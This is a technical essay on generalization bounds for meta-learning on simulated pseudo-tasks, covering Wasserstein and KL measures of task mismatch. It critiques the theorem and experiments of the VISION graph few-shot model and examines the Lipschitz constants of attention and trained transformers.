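Pooling the labels along with the features would not help in the last case. Class numbers are arbitrary, so "class 1" means one background in some pseudo-tasks and the other in the rest. Once the tasks are mixed, the label is independent of the photograph. The same is true of the real tasks, so the pooled distance is still 0.

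Liu and colleagues illustrate a change of task distribution with linear regression. The inputs and the noise have the same distribution in every task, and only the prior on the regression coefficients differs between training and use. Both unlabelled distances are 0 here too, however far apart the priors are. The distance between unlabelled sets is the natural choice for a different problem, distribution regression, in which the model receives a set of unlabelled points and predicts one label for the whole set.

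Published arguments do not always distinguish these distances. In their theorem, Guan and colleagues describe $W_1$ as a distance between "feature distributions", but their proof applies the duality to the loss as a function of a whole task. An older example, *Improving the Generalization of Meta-learning on Unseen Domains via Adversarial Shift* (2021), generates pseudo-tasks from simulated domains and uses a Wasserstein distance between latent features to limit how far those domains may shift, although the goal is good performance on unseen tasks. By contrast, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use a distance between whole prompts, each of which holds a support set and a query.

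### Datasets of k examples

A prompt or a support set is a finite dataset, so such a bound needs a distance between datasets. Two common choices are the average and the sum of the distances between corresponding examples:

$$d_{\text{avg}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho(z_i,z_i'),\qquad d_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho(z_i,z_i').$$

Start with the simplest case, in which every pseudo-task consists of $k$ independent examples from one distribution $p$, and every real task of $k$ independent examples from $q$. Then

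$$W_1^{\text{avg}}(p^{k},q^{k})=W_1(p,q),\qquad W_1^{\text{sum}}(p^{k},q^{k})=k\,W_1(p,q),$$

where $p^k$ is the distribution of a dataset of $k$ independent draws from $p$. To prove the first equation, apply the cheapest plan for single examples to each of the $k$ positions independently. The average cost is $W_1(p,q)$, so the distance is no larger than that. It is no smaller either, because any plan for datasets contains a plan for each position, and each of those costs at least $W_1(p,q)$. The second equation follows because $d_{\text{sum}}$ is $k$ times $d_{\text{avg}}$.

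Switching between the average and summed distances does not change the bound, as long as the Lipschitz constant changes too. A loss that is $L$-Lipschitz under the average is $L/k$-Lipschitz under the sum, while $W_1$ is $k$ times larger under the sum, so their product stays the same. Estimating $W_1$ between single examples but taking $L$ from the summed distance makes the domain-gap term too small by a factor of $k$, which is 25 for the support set of a 5-way 5-shot task.

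Whether the product grows with $k$ depends on the model. If the score is the distance from the query to the mean of the support examples, moving one example by 1 moves the mean by $1/k$, so the support set contributes $W_1(p,q)$ to the bound, whatever $k$ is. If the score is the distance from the query to the nearest support example, moving that example by 1 can change the score by 1, so the contribution is $k\,W_1(p,q)$. With $k=25$ and $W_1(p,q)=0.02$, the contribution is 0.02 for the mean and 0.5 for the nearest example.

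If tasks differ from one another, the distance between datasets under $d_{\text{avg}}$ lies between the pooled distance and the lifted one. In the example with points at 0 and 1, a dataset from a pseudo-task is a series of $k$ coin flips, and changing the minority value to match the majority makes it look like a real task with the fewest changes. The distance is 0 for $k=1$, because the two kinds of task are indistinguishable from one example per task. It rises to 0.31 for $k=5$, 0.42 for $k=25$ and 0.46 for $k=100$, and approaches 1/2 as $k$ grows.

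### The estimation term

Adding pseudo-tasks shrinks the estimation term but not the domain-gap term. Suppose the training error is 0, the domain-gap term is 0.2, and the Rademacher complexity of the model class is $5/\sqrt n$ for $n$ pseudo-tasks. At 95% confidence, 10,000 pseudo-tasks give an estimation term of 0.112 and a bound of 0.312. A million pseudo-tasks reduce the estimation term to 0.011 and the bound to 0.211, but the bound stays above 0.2 however many are added.

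Liu and colleagues prove a version with explicit rates. They train on $n$ tasks with $m$ examples each and then give the model $k$ labelled examples of a real task. Up to constants, its expected error on real tasks exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most

$$n^{-1/s}+m^{-1/d}+m^{-1}+k^{-1/d}+2C\,\mathbb{W}_1(P_{\text{pseudo}},P_{\text{real}}).$$

Here $d$ is the number of feature and label dimensions, and $s$ is roughly the number of dimensions along which tasks vary. The gap is multiplied by 2 because the proof switches from one task distribution to the other twice, once for the trained model and once for the best model. Adding tasks shrinks only the $n^{-1/s}$ term, and does so slowly. If $s=10$, halving that term takes 1,024 times as many tasks. More training cannot reduce the $k^{-1/d}$ term, which reflects how little can be learned about a task from a small support set.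 If the examples lie on a surface of lower dimension, that dimension replaces $d$, provided it is above 2.

Other analyses obtain much faster rates when the task distribution stays the same. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compares several. Older bounds add an error for the number of tasks, $n$, to an error for the number of examples per task, $m$, which gives $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt m$. Bounds that treat both levels in one step give $1/\sqrt{nm}$, and some of the paper's own bounds reach $1/(nm)$, for instance when the model fits its training data perfectly. For 10,000 tasks of 25 examples, ignoring constants, the three rates are 0.21, 0.002 and 0.000004.

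Another fast rate applies to networks that, like PFNs, train on simulated datasets. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, train a network to estimate the parameter that generated each dataset. They bound the mean squared distance between its estimate and the maximum-likelihood estimate, a standard benchmark, on a new dataset. The part of their bound that comes from having finitely many simulated datasets is proportional to

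$$\frac{w\left\{(\log m)^2+\log(en)\right\}+\log(3/\delta)}{n},$$

where $w$ is the number of trainable parameters, $m$ the number of examples per dataset and $n$ the number of simulated datasets. Apart from logarithms, this shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, so ten times as many datasets cut it almost tenfold instead of about threefold. Squared-error loss makes the faster rate possible. As a network gets closer to the best rule, its loss on each dataset differs less from that rule's loss, so chance has less influence on the comparison between them.

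Li and Yang also calculate how many simulated datasets the network needs to match the maximum-likelihood estimate's accuracy as $m$ grows. For very smooth models the number is nearly proportional to $m$, but it includes a high power of $\log m$. With one-dimensional observations, one parameter and $m=100$, their formula gives about 4.4 million. The guarantee for the trained network holds on average over new datasets from the same simulator. It has no term for a change of task distribution. Li and Yang also note that the network may be less accurate for parameter values that the simulator rarely produces.

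### Many tasks from one dataset

These rates assume that the training tasks are independent draws from the task distribution. Guan and colleagues draw all the pseudo-tasks for an experiment from one fixed graph. One of their graphs, Cora, has 2,708 nodes, each representing a scientific paper. These nodes form about 3.7 million pairs, each of which could be used to build a two-class pseudo-task, but all the pairs reuse the same papers.

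The estimation term is still valid if $P_{\text{pseudo}}$ means the distribution of tasks the generator makes from this particular graph. The tasks are independent given the graph, so drawing more of them brings the training error closer to the average error over that distribution. This is the relevant average if the real tasks come from the same graph, as they do in Guan and colleagues' experiments. Any mismatch between the generator's classes and the real ones then belongs in the domain-gap term.

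The number of pseudo-tasks is the wrong sample size for a claim about new graphs, or about papers not yet in this graph. The result for datasets of $k$ examples shows why in a simple case. Suppose a program makes each task by drawing $k$ points at random, with replacement, from a fixed collection of $N$ points. Under $d_{\text{avg}}$, the distance from these tasks to tasks made of fresh points from the population is exactly the distance $W_1$ between the collection and the population. Making more tasks from the same collection does not change that distance. It typically shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$ for data with $d$ effective dimensions, if $d$ is above 2. For $N=2{,}708$ and $d=10$, $N^{-1/d}$ is 0.45.

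### Information-theoretic bounds

Some bounds measure the change of task distribution with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. When all the training tasks come from the source, the bound of Jose and colleagues on the average difference between target error and training error is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{2\sigma^2\left(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P')+I(U;Z_i)\right)}+\text{a within-task term}.$$

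$P$ and $P'$ are the distributions of whole datasets in the source and the target, and $\sigma^2$ is 1/4 for a loss between 0 and 1. The mutual information $I(U;Z_i)$ measures how much the result of meta-training, $U$, depends on the $i$-th training dataset $Z_i$. It serves as the estimation term and should shrink as the number of tasks grows, since $U$ then depends less on each dataset. The within-task term should shrink as the datasets grow. For a loss between 0 and 1, the remaining term is $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P')/2}$, which makes the bound vacuous once the divergence reaches 2.

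Jose and colleagues also prove a high-probability version, which replaces the KL divergence with the log-ratio of each training task's probability in the source to its probability in the target. Someone who wrote the simulator may know how likely it is to produce a given task, but would rarely know how likely that task is in reality.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* divides the mutual information and the KL divergence by $nm$, the total number of training examples. When the examples are independent, the KL divergence between the full training sets grows in proportion to $nm$, so dividing by $nm$ leaves the divergence between single examples, which does not shrink as examples are added.

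The factor that separated the summed distance from the averaged one also appears here. With one source task, one target task, 25 independent examples per dataset and a divergence of 0.02 per example, the divergence between whole datasets is $25\times0.02=0.5$. The mismatch part of the bound by Jose and colleagues is then 0.5, while the mismatch part of the bound that divides by the number of examples is 0.1.

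The same paper gives a separate bound for training on a broad set of tasks and testing on a narrow subset, because in that case the KL term would remain however much data there was. This bound sums a contribution from every training task but divides by only the number of training tasks in the subset. Adding thousands of weakly related tasks adds terms to the sum without changing the divisor, so the bound can get worse.

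KL bounds do not require a smooth loss, so they suit classification errors, which jump between 0 and 1, but the divergence can be infinite. Jose and colleagues have to assume that the source produces nothing that the target never does. Pseudo-tasks easily break that assumption, even if only one simulated dataset in a thousand is of a kind that never occurs in reality. Omissions have a much smaller effect. If a simulator never produces a tenth of the real datasets and otherwise matches them exactly, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105, and the mismatch part of the bound is 0.23.

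Rounding alone can make the KL divergence infinite. Suppose a simulator produces continuous measurements, and the real tables contain the same measurements rounded to two decimal places. A simulated value almost never falls exactly on a rounded one, so the divergence is infinite. By contrast, the Wasserstein distance is at most about 0.0025 per measurement, the average rounding error.

The KL divergence can also give the more useful bound. Suppose the real tasks match the simulated ones, except that 1% of them have measurements in grams instead of kilograms, which puts them at a distance of 1,000 from anything simulated. This adds 10 to the Wasserstein distance, so inequality (4) is useless unless $L$ is tiny. But the KL divergence is only 0.01, so the mismatch part of its bound is 0.07.

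## The bound applied: a graph model trained only on pseudo-tasks

VISION, which Guan and colleagues presented in August 2026 at KDD, a data-mining conference, classifies the nodes of a graph. In Cora, the graph of scientific papers, each edge is a citation and a node's label is the paper's research topic. A real task consists of a few labelled papers from each of two topics and some unlabelled papers to sort into those topics. Guan and colleagues also presented a theorem meant to explain why a model trained only on pseudo-tasks should do well on real ones.

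Researchers usually divide a graph's classes into three groups, for training, validation and testing. They split Cora's seven topics into groups of three, two and two. Most earlier methods train on labelled tasks from the first group. VISION trains without labels, on pseudo-tasks drawn from the whole graph. Its training data therefore includes the features and links of papers on the test topics, but not their labels.

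### How the generator builds a pseudo-task

The generator starts by mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. Let $x_i$ be the features of node $i$, and let $d_i$ be its number of neighbours, counting the node itself. The smoothed features are

$$\bar x_i=\sum_{j}\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}},$$

where the sum runs over node $i$ and its neighbours. A gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 then sets how much weight they get:

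$$g_i=\frac{1+\cos(x_i,\bar x_i)}{2},\qquad \tilde x_i=(1-g_i)\,x_i+g_i\,\bar x_i.$$

The mixture gives more weight to the neighbourhood when a paper resembles it, which should average out noise, and more to the paper's own features when it doesn't. For example, if $x_i=(1,0)$ and $\bar x_i=(0.6,0.8)$, the cosine is 0.6, the gate is 0.8 and the mixture is $(0.68,0.64)$. If the features are word counts, which are never negative, the gate is always above one half, so the neighbourhood gets most of the weight. Guan and colleagues describe the gate as learned, but the formula has no trainable parameters, and the program computes the gated features once, before training.

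To make an $N$-way $K$-shot pseudo-task with $M$ queries per class, the generator then follows four steps:

1. Draw $N$ nodes at random from the whole graph. These are the anchors, and each stands for one pseudo-class, though two anchors may in fact share a class.
2. For the first anchor, draw a pool of 4,096 candidate nodes and take the $K+M$ whose gated features are most similar to the anchor's.
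3. Do the same for each remaining anchor, leaving out nodes that an earlier anchor has taken.
4. In each group, put the first $K$ nodes in the support set and the other $M$ in the query set.

Cora, CiteSeer and Cora-ML each have fewer than 4,096 nodes, so the pool can be the entire graph. ogbn-arxiv has 169,343 papers, so the pool is a random 2.4% of the nodes, and the members of a group are less alike than the anchor's true nearest neighbours would be. Changing the pool size made little difference to accuracy in the paper's tests.

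These groups probably make pseudo-tasks easier than real tasks. The support set of a real task is a random sample of a class and can include untypical papers, whereas every node in a pseudo-task is close to its anchor. If the program lists each group in order of similarity, the support nodes are the closest of all. The exclusion rule also means that when two anchors are close together, the first gets the nearest nodes and the second gets only what is left.

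An earlier method, NaQ, also used similar nodes as queries. Jung, Seo and colleagues introduced it in *Unsupervised Episode Generation for Graph Meta-learning* (2023). NaQ draws random nodes as the support set and takes the nodes most similar to each as that node's queries. One version compares raw features, and another measures closeness in the graph. NaQ always uses a single support node per class, to keep the classes as distinct as possible. Guan and colleagues do not cite NaQ or compare VISION with it.

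### The network

VISION processes a whole task in one forward pass, without fine-tuning. It first subtracts the task's mean feature vector from every node's features. It then projects each node into a 256-dimensional space and adds a learned vector that marks the node as a query or as a support example of a particular class. In each of two transformer layers, a node gathers information from up to 30 of its neighbours in the graph and, separately, from all the support nodes. A gate then mixes the two results. To classify a query, the model compares the query's final vector with the average vector of each class's support nodes by cosine similarity, and averages the scores from three such comparisons. The training loss combines cross-entropy on the query labels with a contrastive loss that pulls queries towards support nodes of the same class.

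The network receives gated features in training but raw features in testing. Even if the pseudo-tasks had the same nodes and labels as the real tasks, their features would generally differ. The node in the example above would move from $(0.68,0.64)$ to $(1,0)$, a distance of 0.72.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 5.1 concerns the model $\hat f$ with the lowest average loss on $n$ pseudo-tasks. It states that, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

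$$R_{\text{real}}(\hat f)\le\hat R_{\text{pseudo}}(\hat f)+\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)+L\,W_1(P^{\phi}_{\text{pseudo}},P^{\phi}_{\text{real}}).$$

The superscript $\phi$ means that the distance is between features after the network has subtracted each task's mean. The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and $L$-Lipschitz in the input features, and that the joint error $\lambda$ is small.

The proof splits the error on real tasks into two parts:

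$$R_{\text{real}}(\hat f)\le R_{\text{pseudo}}(\hat f)+\left|R_{\text{real}}(\hat f)-R_{\text{pseudo}}(\hat f)\right|.$$

The first step bounds $R_{\text{pseudo}}(\hat f)$ with the Rademacher inequality for training on finitely many tasks. The second step applies Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, as in inequality (1), with the loss as the Lipschitz function:

$$\left|R_{\text{real}}(\hat f)-R_{\text{pseudo}}(\hat f)\right|\le L\,W_1(P^{\phi}_{\text{real}},P^{\phi}_{\text{pseudo}}).$$

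Adding the two results gives a bound, but not quite the one in the theorem.

| | Theorem | Proof in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Rademacher complexity | $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)$ | $2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)$ |
| Confidence term | none | $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ |
| Meaning of $\phi$ | normalisation | feature extractor and normalisation |
| Loss is Lipschitz in | input features | task representations |
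| Joint error $\lambda$ | in the text, not in the inequality | absent |

The missing confidence term makes the displayed inequality false in general. Suppose the class contains a single model, and the pseudo-tasks have the same distribution as the real tasks. Then the complexity and the distance are both zero, so the theorem would imply that the model's true loss is almost never above its average loss on the $n$ training tasks. But a sample average falls below the true average about half the time. The version in the appendix does not have this problem. In the earlier example with 10,000 pseudo-tasks, the theorem's formula would give an estimation term of 0.05 instead of 0.112.

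The theorem covers only the model with the lowest training loss, which an optimiser is unlikely to find exactly. This restriction is unnecessary, because the Rademacher inequality holds for every model in the class at once.

### Checking the premises

VISION's classification loss is bounded, as the theorem requires, because its scores are cosine similarities multiplied by a learned temperature $t$. With $N$ classes, the cross-entropy cannot exceed $\ln(1+(N-1)e^{2t})$. But the confidence term in the proof assumes a loss between 0 and 1, and it must grow in proportion for a larger range. With $t=10$ and five classes, the loss can reach 21.4, which raises the term from 0.012 to 0.26 for 10,000 pseudo-tasks at 95% confidence.

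For the Lipschitz premise, Guan and colleagues point to the network's activation functions and layer normalisation, without calculating a value for $L$.

The two meanings of $\phi$ matter because $L$ and $W_1$ must be measured on the same features, just as they must use the same distance between datasets. If a feature extractor halves every distance, measuring $L$ at its input and $W_1$ at its output makes the domain-gap term half as large as it should be. If the extractor has trainable layers, $L$ and $W_1$ also change during training.

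The theorem describes $\lambda$ as "the optimal joint error (assumed small)", but $\lambda$ appears in neither the inequality nor the proof. The proof applies duality directly to the loss. When the distance is between features, this step is valid only if pseudo-tasks and real tasks share a labelling rule and the expected loss is Lipschitz. The theorem states neither condition. Guan and colleagues argue in a remark after the theorem that their sampling imitates the homophily of real networks, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. This is a reason to expect similar labelling, but the bound has no term for any difference that remains. Adding $\lambda$ to the inequality would not repair the proof, because the argument that uses $\lambda$ relies on smooth models and has $2K$ where the theorem has $L$.

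For a loss between 0 and 1, combining inequality (4) with the Rademacher inequality gives a sound version of the bound. This version needs no $\lambda$. It keeps the complexity and confidence terms from the appendix, measures the distance between labelled tasks, and takes $L$ with respect to that distance.

In practice, we can avoid the complexity term by measuring the trained model's loss on new pseudo-tasks generated after training, because the model was not fitted to them. With a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 new pseudo-tasks, the true pseudo-task loss is at most 0.012 above the measured average, at 95% confidence, however large the network is. The domain-gap term remains uncertain.

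Guan and colleagues write that VISION explicitly minimises this term, but the training loss contains no distance between pseudo-tasks and real tasks, so training does not minimise one directly. The two mechanisms they cite, the sampling rule and the normalisation, are fixed operations, and either could reduce the distance without minimising it. They also claim a tighter bound than conventional meta-learning methods have, but the theorem includes no such comparison. Nothing in the theorem is specific to VISION's network, so it would apply to any other model that met the premises.

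### Other theory from the same group

A corollary in the same paper concerns the benefit of attending to the support set. It states that this attention reduces the variance of a query's representation by about $\gamma\sigma^2/K$, where $\gamma$ is an "attention gain factor", $\sigma^2$ is the noise in each support example and $K$ is the number of examples per class. With $\gamma$ fixed, this would mean that the benefit shrinks as $K$ grows. The proof suggests the opposite. It mixes a local estimate of variance $V$ with an average of $K$ support examples, and if the two are independent and the gate is $g$, the mixture has variance

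$$(1-g)^2V+\frac{g^2\sigma^2}{K}.$$

With $V=\sigma^2=1$ and $g=0.5$, the variance falls from 1 to 0.5 with one example per class and to 0.3 with five. But the variance can also rise. Keeping $\sigma^2=1$ but setting $V=0.1$ and $g=0.9$, one example per class raises it from 0.1 to about 0.81. The calculation covers variation within a task and doesn't measure the distance between pseudo-tasks and real tasks.

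Some of the same researchers had already published bounds for two other graph models, SMILE and GRACE. *Dual-level Mixup for Graph Few-shot Learning with Fewer Tasks* (2025) bounds the difference between source and target tasks for SMILE by a quantity that shrinks to zero as the query sets grow. This can be right only if every function in the class under study has the same average on source and target. *Graph Few-Shot Learning via Adaptive Spectrum Experts and Cross-Set Distribution Calibration* (2025) gives a bound for GRACE that includes the Wasserstein distance between the support and query sets, which the theorem assumes is at most some number $\delta$. VISION's theorem at least has an explicit term for the mismatch between training tasks and test tasks.

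### Accuracy on real tasks

Guan and colleagues tested VISION on six graphs, in 21 combinations of graph, number of classes and number of labelled examples. Each result is the average of five runs of 100 test tasks. Compared with 19 other methods, VISION had the highest accuracy in all 21 combinations. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.3 percentage points, on CiteSeer, to 10.3, on the co-authorship graph Coauthor-CS.

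On 5-way 3-shot tasks from CoraFull, a larger citation graph with 70 topics, VISION reached 80.23%. The best baseline, SMILE, which trains on labelled tasks, reached 74.04%. On 10-way 5-shot tasks from ogbn-arxiv, where random guessing would score 10%, VISION reached 52.79% (±1.00), against 51.11% (±0.73) for the best baseline. These two ranges just overlap.

The comparison leaves out two strong models from overlapping teams, GRACE and STAR. GRACE trains on labelled tasks. STAR, from *Enhancing Unsupervised Graph Few-shot Learning via Set Functions and Optimal Transport* (Liu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2025), learns features without labels by contrasting altered copies of the graph. At test time, it uses an optimal transport plan to shift the support examples towards the queries, then trains a linear classifier on the shifted examples.

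| Real tasks | VISION | Best baseline in VISION's paper | STAR | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraFull, 5-way 3-shot | 80.23% | 74.04% | 77.77% | 78.22% |
| Coauthor-CS, 5-way 3-shot | 93.20% | 82.93% | 88.08% | 86.03% |
| Cora, 2-way 5-shot | 86.02% | 85.22% | 88.87% | 86.19% |
| CiteSeer, 2-way 3-shot | 74.09% | 73.79% | 76.50% | 75.67% |
| ogbn-arxiv, 5-way 3-shot | 62.61% | 57.35% | 61.15% | 62.31% |
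| ogbn-arxiv, 10-way 5-shot | 52.79% | 51.11% | 55.80% | 55.07% |

STAR and GRACE each share 18 settings with VISION, and each has higher reported accuracy than VISION in 10 of them. The papers sampled their test tasks separately, so small differences mean little, but VISION is not clearly the best method. Still, it comes close to GRACE's accuracy without any labelled training tasks, and unlike STAR, it trains no classifier at test time.

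The CoraFull results need particular caution. The VISION and STAR papers share 15 baselines, which do not include SMILE. All 60 accuracies for these baselines on CoraFull match to two decimal places, but the papers describe different splits. Liu, Giunchiglia and colleagues describe one with 25 test classes and 50 test tasks per run, and Guan and colleagues describe one with 15 test classes and 100 tasks per run. Separate experiments would almost never match so exactly. Most likely, the baseline figures come from the earlier split. If so, different test classes could explain part of VISION's lead over these methods.

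The real tasks are also less varied than the number of test tasks suggests. Cora, CiteSeer and Cora-ML each have only two test classes, so every 2-way test task on a given dataset uses the same two. Similarly, Coauthor-CS has five test classes, all used in every 5-way task, and ogbn-arxiv has ten, all used in every 10-way task. If the split stays the same from run to run, the test tasks in 13 of the 21 settings therefore differ only in which nodes they contain. The margins reported for these settings reflect the choice of nodes and do not measure how accuracy would vary across other sets of classes.

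### What the experiments leave untested

Guan and colleagues also tested versions of the network with parts removed. On 5-way 5-shot tasks from ogbn-arxiv, accuracy fell from 66.62% to 54.22% without the role vectors, to 53.42% without attention to the support set, and to 47.79% without information from neighbouring nodes. Each removal lowered accuracy in all 21 settings, which is good evidence that the network uses all three parts.

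All of these tests use the same pseudo-tasks. No version of VISION trains on labelled tasks, on pseudo-tasks from raw features, or without the normalisation step, so the results cannot separate the effect of the generator from that of the network. Jung and colleagues tested their own generator more directly by training the same type of model, a prototypical network, on either labelled tasks or pseudo-tasks. On 10-way 5-shot tasks from ogbn-arxiv, accuracy was 46.11% after training on labelled tasks and 58.18% after training on pseudo-tasks. Pseudo-tasks can therefore be the better training material, although part of the advantage may come from using every node in the graph, including those from the test classes.

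The VISION paper does not give a value for $L$ or $W_1$ in its main text or appendix, so nobody can calculate the bound from the published results. The reported accuracies cannot replace these values, because accuracy on real tasks concerns only the left side of the inequality.

The experiments measure the share of wrong labels, which is not Lipschitz, but a bound on the cross-entropy also limits that share. Whenever the model picks the wrong class, it gives the right one a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least $\ln2$, or about 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. Guessing on 5-way tasks is wrong 80% of the time, so the bound on the cross-entropy would have to be below about 0.55 to show that VISION beats guessing.

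A model's losses give a minimum for the domain-gap term, even when $L$ and $W_1$ are unknown. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.10 on pseudo-tasks and 0.47 on real tasks, with enough tasks of both kinds to make the estimation error negligible. Any valid domain-gap term must then be at least 0.37. If a term calculated from the measured distance were smaller, at least one premise of the theorem would have to be false. Guan and colleagues report VISION's performance on real tasks but not on pseudo-tasks, so their results are not enough to calculate this minimum.

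## The smoothness assumption: when a small distance guarantees little

The domain-gap term multiplies the distance $W_1$ by the Lipschitz constant $L$, so a small distance guarantees a small term only if $L$ is bounded. Guan and colleagues give two reasons why VISION should make the distance small, but they discuss $L$ only in a parenthesis in the appendix.

### Only the product matters

Multiply every feature by a constant $c$. All distances grow by a factor of $c$, so $W_1$ does too. A loss that used to change by at most $L$ per unit of distance now changes by at most $L/c$, and the product stays the same:

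$$\frac{L}{c}\times c\,W_1=L\,W_1.$$

A network can therefore make $W_1$ as small as we like without improving. If its early layers shrink the features by a factor of 1,000, $W_1$ falls by the same factor, and the later layers can undo the change by becoming 1,000 times steeper. A drop in $W_1$ from 0.5 to 0.0005 therefore shows nothing about the bound unless the paper also reports how $L$ changed.

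Shrinking the outputs doesn't help either. Dividing a classifier's scores by $L$ makes them 1-Lipschitz and leaves every prediction unchanged, a point Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) repeat from earlier work in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. But the division changes the loss. If the right class beats the wrong one by 10 points, the cross-entropy is 0.00005. Dividing the scores by 100 reduces the lead to 0.1 and raises the cross-entropy to 0.644, close to the 0.693 of a coin flip. The bound then has a smaller domain-gap term but a much larger source error.

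The simplest bad case has only two points. Put all the pseudo-data at 0 and all the real data at $\delta$, and suppose that a model's loss is 0 at the first point and 1 at the second. Then $W_1=\delta$. The loss rises by 1 over a distance of $\delta$, so $L$ is at least $1/\delta$, and

$$L\,W_1\ge\frac1\delta\times\delta=1,$$

however small $\delta$ is. With $\delta=0.001$ the two datasets look almost identical, but the bound is vacuous. It has to be, because the model is wrong on every real example.

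By the same reasoning, any gap between losses sets a minimum for $L$. In the earlier example, where the domain-gap term had to be at least 0.37, a $W_1$ of 0.01 would require $L$ to be at least 37. So a small distance guarantees little unless something else, such as a constraint on the network's weights, keeps $L$ small.

### Bounded activations

Guan and colleagues write that their use of "bounded activation functions like Tanh/GELU and LayerNorm" satisfies the Lipschitz condition. GELU is not bounded, because it passes large positive inputs through almost unchanged. But the condition requires a bounded slope, and GELU's slope is at most 1.1289, according to Newhouse and colleagues.

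Bounded outputs do not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant. The function $\tanh(1000x)$ stays between $-1$ and 1, but its slope at 0 is 1,000. The function $\sqrt{x}$ is bounded on the interval from 0 to 1, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant there because its slope grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0.

A network's weights can make its Lipschitz constant large. A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A stack of layers has a constant no larger than the product of the layers' constants. Six layers that each stretch by up to 5 could together stretch by up to 15,625, and the activation function does not prevent this.

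The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far higher than the network's true constant, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled constants. Suppose one layer multiplies the first feature by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the two constants is 100, but together the layers change nothing, so the true constant is 1. Computing the true constant of a large network is intractable in general, so in practice people use upper bounds.

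LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's features and divides by their standard deviation. If the features are nearly equal, the standard deviation is close to zero and the division magnifies tiny differences. Implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to prevent division by zero. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this constant makes LayerNorm Lipschitz. With learned scales of 1, its steepest slope in Euclidean distance is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or about 316 for the common choice $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. Where the features have variance 1, the slope is at most 1.

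VISION's last step has a similar weak point. It scores a query by cosine similarity, which depends only on a vector's direction. If the final vector moves from $(0.001,0)$ to $(-0.001,0)$, a distance of 0.002, its cosine with $(1,0)$ goes from 1 to $-1$, a slope of 1,000 before multiplying by the learned temperature. The loss is Lipschitz only if the network keeps these vectors away from zero, which the proof does not show.

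### Attention is smooth only on bounded inputs

Attention replaces each token, or input vector, with a weighted average of all the tokens. In the standard version, the weights depend on the dot products between tokens. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Their proof uses a token at zero. Suppose there are three one-dimensional tokens, 0, 10 and $-10$, and all the learned weights are 1. The first token's dot product with every token is 0, so it attends to all three equally and its output is their mean, 0. If it moves to 0.1, its dot products with the other two become 1 and $-1$, it attends to 10 about seven times as strongly as to $-10$, and its output rises to about 5.8. In general, the slope at zero is the variance of the tokens plus $1/n$ for $n$ tokens, which is 67 here. With tokens at 100 and $-100$ it would be 6,667.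 The slope has no upper limit because the tokens can be any distance apart.

The steepness of attention comes from multiplying tokens by each other, so the size of one token sets how sensitive the scores are to another. The softmax function, which turns these dot products into weights, does not cause it. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the function's Lipschitz constant is at most one half, and in the paper's tests on image transformers the measured constant stayed below that.

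Attention is Lipschitz if the tokens stay within a fixed radius, since any continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz on a closed, bounded and convex region. VISION meets this condition because it passes its input tokens through LayerNorm. However, Kim and colleagues warn that a function's Lipschitz constant can be too large to be useful.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) later estimated that size in *How Smooth Is Attention?* They proved that for $n$ tokens within a given radius, the constant of one attention layer is at most $C\sqrt n$, where $C$ depends on the weights and the radius. They also measured the local constant, which is the steepest slope at a particular input, in the language models BERT and GPT-2. It grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ on ordinary text and like $\sqrt n$ on inputs constructed to be difficult. At these rates, going from 16 tokens to 256 would double the local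 constant on ordinary text and quadruple it on the difficult inputs.

The local constant also depends on how a token's attention is distributed. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) bounds it using the slope of the softmax at the model's attention weights for that input. The slope is at its maximum, 0.5, when a token's attention is split equally between two others, and falls to about 0.02 when one of them gets 99%. A layer whose attention is usually concentrated on one token can therefore be very flat at one input and steep at another, where its attention is close to switching between tokens.

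### Constants of trained transformers

Newhouse and colleagues trained 145-million-parameter transformers to predict the next token of internet text while limiting the spectral norms of the weights. They also removed LayerNorm and changed the attention so they could calculate an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant. For comparison, they trained LipsFormer, an earlier design that makes the components Lipschitz but does not constrain the weights during training.

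| Transformer | Upper bound on Lipschitz constant | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights tightly constrained | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| LipsFormer | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Weights loosely constrained | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weights more loosely constrained, four times as much text | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

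With a constant of $10^{264}$, the domain-gap term is vacuous unless $W_1$ is below $10^{-264}$. The ordinary transformer, which resembles the models people use, has no finite bound.

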